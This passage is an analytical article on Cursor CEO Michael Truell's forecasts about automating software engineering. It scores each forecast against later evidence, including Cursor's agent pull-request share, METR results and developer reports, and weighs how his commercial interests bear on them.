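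Lin's agents had a more encouraging result on Cursor's own codebase, where they moved the editor from one interface framework, Solid, to another, React. The job took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. In January 2026 the migrated code was passing Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful review. Review is becoming a bottleneck elsewhere too. At the NTT Upgrade event, which Buntz covered, Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, said a large insurance company had gone from writing 150,000 lines of code a week to about 800,000, and its code review was breaking down. Even careful reviewers judge one change at a time, and hundreds of changes that each look acceptable can together make a codebase worse.

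### Which obstacles are left?

Using software through a screen is the obstacle closest to being solved, because agents can now do it as part of ordinary work. Engineers have worked around two others. Search and notes make up for some of what a model can't remember, and planners keep agents working toward the goal of a long job, which no single agent could do alone. Models still don't retain what they learn from their work, so these methods have to supply the knowledge again for each task.

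Keeping large software sound over many years remains the hardest of the problems Truell raises. The swarms did best where a standard, a set of tests or a proof checker could reveal their mistakes. A company's old billing system seldom has a complete specification, and often only the engineers who know what it should do can tell whether a change is right.

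## How soon does he expect software engineering to be automated, and how have his forecasts held up?

Truell expected these obstacles to slow automation but not stop it, and between June 2025 and February 2026 he forecast how far it would get by particular dates. He made the earliest of these forecasts around the start of June, in an interview with Stratechery (2025), Ben Thompson's newsletter about the technology business. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, professional engineers might have AI do 20 to 25 percent of their job from start to finish. When Newton repeated this to him in August and asked for an update, Truell said such things were "really hard to predict" and gave a figure for a later date instead.

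On How to Build the Future, released on 11 June 2025, Truell said that AI wrote 40 to 50 percent of the lines of code produced in Cursor, though professionals still had to review them. The Stratechery figure is lower because it counts only work that an engineer can leave to AI. Truell also said on How to Build the Future that Cursor wanted to create a higher-level way of building software over the next five to ten years.

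Truell made his boldest forecast in "The third era of AI software development", a February 2026 post. Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026) describes it in detail.

| Date | Forecast | Hedge | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2025 | Engineers hand off 20 to 25 percent of their job end to end | "Maybe" | December 2025 to June 2026 | Probably met at leading AI companies, unproven for the profession |
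| June 2025 | People define how software looks and works, without low-level code | As much the company's aim as a prediction | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
| August 2025 | AI "could probably do over half of programming as it exists today" | "In the bull case", "a year or so" | About August 2026 | Plausible on METR's test tasks, unproven in everyday work |
| August 2025 | AI takes decades to transform the world | "My best guess" | No date | Too early to score |
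| February 2026 | Cloud agents do the "vast majority" of development work | Problems with tests and tools remain | February 2027 | Not due, and far above Cursor's 35 percent of pull requests in February 2026 |

### Why he hedged

Truell gave Newton the forecast of "over half" right after listing the obstacles to 100 percent, ending with "many unknown unknowns". He presented it as a bull case, an investor's term for the optimistic scenario, and didn't say how likely he thought it was, so a miss would not strictly prove him wrong.

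The rest of the sentence is more exact. He meant work that starts with a high-level text instruction and ends with changes throughout a codebase, which excludes autocomplete. "Could" makes it a claim about what AI is able to do, whether or not companies let it. "As it exists today" fixes the total at the programming people did in 2025, so new work created because software is cheaper doesn't count.

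Unknown unknowns can also be solutions. For example, Cursor's agents now use shared notes, which Truell had not listed among the possible ways to learn a codebase.

Newton objected that the length of the tasks AI could complete kept doubling, and that people seldom work on very long single tasks anyway. Truell agreed but cited self-driving cars as a warning. He recalled that in 2017 people thought self-driving would be finished and deployed within a year. Eight years later, Waymo was running a commercial service in San Francisco, but big barriers to wider use remained. He also thought driving was a "much lower-ceiling task" than some of what people in AI were now promising.

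A car has to be right the first time, which weakens the comparison with code. A programmer can run an agent's change on a spare computer, reject it if it fails, and restore the previous version if a fault appears after release. Clive Thompson, who interviewed more than 70 developers for the New York Times Magazine, reports their view that coding has "a unique quality" that lets them tether their AIs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

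Partial success is also worth more in programming than in driving. A car that handles 95 percent of a journey still needs a driver for all of it, whereas an agent that fixes half the bugs on a list saves someone the work of fixing those. AI could therefore do half of programming even if full automation is as far off as Truell feared.

Some mistakes in software can't be reversed, though. If a faulty change charges a shop's customers twice, restoring the old code does not return their money. Old codebases also contain odd cases that no test covers, similar to the rare road situations that held up self-driving.

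The analogy with self-driving cars will fit better if Cursor achieves its goal. Since the sale to SpaceX, it has described that goal as "self-driving codebases", in which agents merge pull requests, manage releases and monitor the software that customers are using. A person can now stop a bad change at any of those stages, so an agent in charge of all of them would have to be nearly as reliable as a self-driving car.

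Newton also asked where Truell stood between people who expected a very different world by 2027 or 2028 and people who thought the process would take decades. Truell put himself in the "messy middle", saying AI would be a very big technological shift but would still take decades. He said that in early 2022, some people asked the founders why they were working on AI at all, since there didn't seem to be much to do there. Others asked why they would build any application when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, would wipe it out by perhaps 2024 or 2025.

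Both groups had been wrong by the time he spoke, but the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025 is weak evidence that the rest will take decades. He based that forecast on his estimate that the field produces one major idea about every three years. He also gave no measure of "transformational", so the forecast is almost impossible to score before the decades are over.

### The third era

Six months later, Truell was much less cautious. His February 2026 post, as Wallstreetcn recounts it, divides AI coding into three eras. In the first, Tab dominated for nearly two years and took over predictable, repetitive edits. In the second, programmers direct agents in conversation, prompting, checking and correcting them along the way. He thought this era might last less than a year.

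In the third, cloud agents work alone for hours and return logs, recordings and a live preview of the result. A programmer can run only a few agents on her own machine, because they compete with her other programs for computing power and keep needing her answers. Running each agent on its own remote computer removes both limits.

Truell supported this with figures from Cursor, where agent use had grown 15-fold in a year. In March 2025 Cursor had 2.5 Tab users for every agent user, but by the time of the post it had two agent users for every Tab user. He said many customers no longer touched the Tab key.

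The ratio of agent users to Tab users therefore rose fivefold, from 0.4 to 2. If the 15-fold growth refers to people, the number of Tab users must have tripled over the same year, so autocomplete was still spreading. If it refers to requests, each agent user may have been making more of them. In either case, these numbers include agents that a programmer watches, so they are mostly evidence that the second era had arrived.

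One figure does measure the third. Cloud agents had produced 35 percent of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally. Truell also wrote that agents produce nearly all the code of developers who have adopted the new way of working. These developers start several agents at once and spend their time breaking down problems, reviewing results and giving feedback. Both claims can be true, because a developer can steer an agent closely through a pull request without typing any of the code.

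Truell expected cloud agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year, but conceded that the industry was not ready. One developer can work around a test that fails at random, but in a large company such a test can interrupt every agent's run. Agents also need access to all the tools and background information that a task requires.

Checking the results was another problem. In Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, a speaker from Cursor said that its agents now test their own changes and return a short video of the result, so reviewers can start with the video instead of the code. Staff used to avoid giving one task to four models because it meant reading perhaps 700 lines of code from each, but they are happy to watch four 20-second videos. The speaker added that the videos don't replace reading the code.

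In *Meet the new Cursor* (April 2026), Truell and Asif introduced an interface built around agents. They wrote that agents now produced most of Cursor's own code, but engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents" and jumping between conversations, terminals and windows. They promised to keep investing in the traditional editor "until codebases are self-driving".

Some customers didn't want to be managers. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026) quotes one who said the new view made you "lose any connection to your code". Another found the constant reviewing and switching so tiring that they could barely concentrate.

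### Why a share of pull requests is not a share of work

A pull request can correct one word or replace a payment system, so the share of pull requests that agents make can differ from their share of the work. Suppose a company merges 100 pull requests. Cloud agents made 35, each of which saved a person one hour, and the other 65 took a person four hours each. The agents then did 35 of the 295 hours of work, or about 12 percent. If a person also spent 15 minutes describing and reviewing each pull request the agents made, the net saving falls to about 26 hours, or 9 percent.

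Truell didn't say how large Cursor's pull requests were. For the 35 percent made by agents to amount to 20 percent of the work, the bottom of his Stratechery range, the average agent pull request would have to account for at least 46 percent as much work as the average of the others. That is plausible at a company whose staff build agents, but engineers tend to delegate small, well-defined jobs first.

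By the same arithmetic, the forecast for February 2027 is demanding. If "vast majority" means 80 percent of the work, and agents' pull requests stay a quarter the size of the rest, agents would have to produce about 94 of every 100 pull requests. They could reach 80 percent with fewer pull requests by taking on larger jobs, which Cursor is trying to make possible.

The calculation can also understate what AI does, since agents may have written most of the code in the other 65 under supervision. A University of Chicago study measured some of that help, and Fortune (2025) reports its finding that teams using Cursor at large companies merged 39 percent more pull requests than nonusers. If the pull requests were equally large and the teams worked the same hours, each one took Cursor users 28 percent less time. This fits Truell's remark to Newton that eight hours of work took five or six at some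 companies. However, these figures measure how fast engineers work, not the delegation that Truell's forecasts concern.

### The forecasts that have fallen due

The Stratechery window ran from December 2025 to June 2026, and agents did improve sharply around then. On Latent Space in March 2026, the Cursor speakers agreed that models had not been good enough for this kind of autonomous work even six months earlier. They credited Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 with much of the change.

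Reports from engineers suggest the same, though most of them are about who types the code. In February, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. In April, Willison said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that there was probably 95 percent of his code that he had not typed himself. His examples included telling a model to rename a variable or add a particular line. Someone who gives such detailed instructions has not handed off a quarter of the job, even though the model does the typing.

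Agents were also much less common outside the leading companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in February 2026 Claude Code wrote about 4 percent of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. A commit is a saved set of changes, usually smaller than a pull request. The firm expected the share to pass 20 percent by the end of the year. The estimate leaves out other agents and private company code, and it includes hobby projects, so it doesn't directly measure how much professionals delegated. Still, such a low share makes it doubtful that the typical engineer had handed off 20 percent of their work by June.

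The "over half" forecast came due in August 2026. It is harder to score because it concerns a share of all programming, whereas METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In November, METR found that the best models succeeded half the time on well-specified tasks that take a person about a week. As Newton had pointed out, people seldom work on single tasks that long. So if ordinary programming were as well specified as METR's tasks, AI could probably do more than half of it.

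Naam's comparison found that AI handled much shorter tasks in everyday work at OpenAI and Google than METR's scale would suggest. At Cursor, cloud agents accounted for 35 percent of pull requests in February, which is below half, though that figure predates the deadline by six months and excludes work that agents did under supervision. Truell's optimistic case is therefore plausible as a claim about what AI could do, but there is little sign that companies had handed half of their programming to AI by August.

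The forecast for February 2027 is much harder to meet. Even by a simple count of pull requests, the cloud agents' share at Cursor would have to more than double within a year to reach 80 percent, and most companies probably started from a lower share. The forecast is easier to meet if "done by agents" includes work that a person plans, corrects and reviews. Truell assigns people those jobs in his post, so he probably didn't mean that agents would complete the work unaided.

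### Did he change his mind?

In August 2025 Truell's optimistic case for a year ahead was "over half", but by February 2026 he simply expected "the vast majority" a year ahead. The second forecast falls due only about six months after the first, covers a much larger share, and concerns what agents will do, which is a stricter test than what they could do. He had clearly become more optimistic about programming, and he had a reason to, because models had improved that winter.

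When Truell said "decades", he was talking about AI's effect on the whole world. That is consistent with expecting faster change in programming, which he thinks suits AI unusually well.

His commercial interest changed over the same months. When he spoke to Newton, Cursor was mainly an editor for professionals who steer AI closely. Newton noted in his introduction that many people in the Bay Area expected superintelligence to make products like Cursor pointless, so Cursor stood to sell the most if the transition was slow and uneven. By February 2026 its newest product was the cloud agent, and Truell's post appeared around the time of a major cloud agent release, so a fast transition to cloud agents now suited the company better.

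Cursor's pricing gave it a further stake in Truell's forecasts. In 2025 it changed its monthly allowance from a number of requests to an amount of computing, because agents were working longer on each request. Truell told Newton that computing per programmer would probably rise, and that the bill might come to resemble what companies pay for cloud servers. If cloud agents do most of the work, customers will spend much more on computing.

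This interest affects each forecast differently. The Stratechery figure was modest and due within a year, so exaggerating would have been risky because customers could soon compare it with their own experience. The five-to-ten-year forecast describes Cursor's product plan, and it will be hard to hold against him for a long time. Even the admission about micromanaging helped sell the new interface, which was meant to fix that problem.

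However, a commercial interest in coding agents doesn't determine how extreme a person's forecast will be. In the same month as Truell's post, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and had briefly left Anthropic for Cursor the previous summer, thought the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. Cherny had a competing agent to promote, and Truell had as much to gain from making the same forecast, but Truell predicted that engineers would keep their jobs and do different work.
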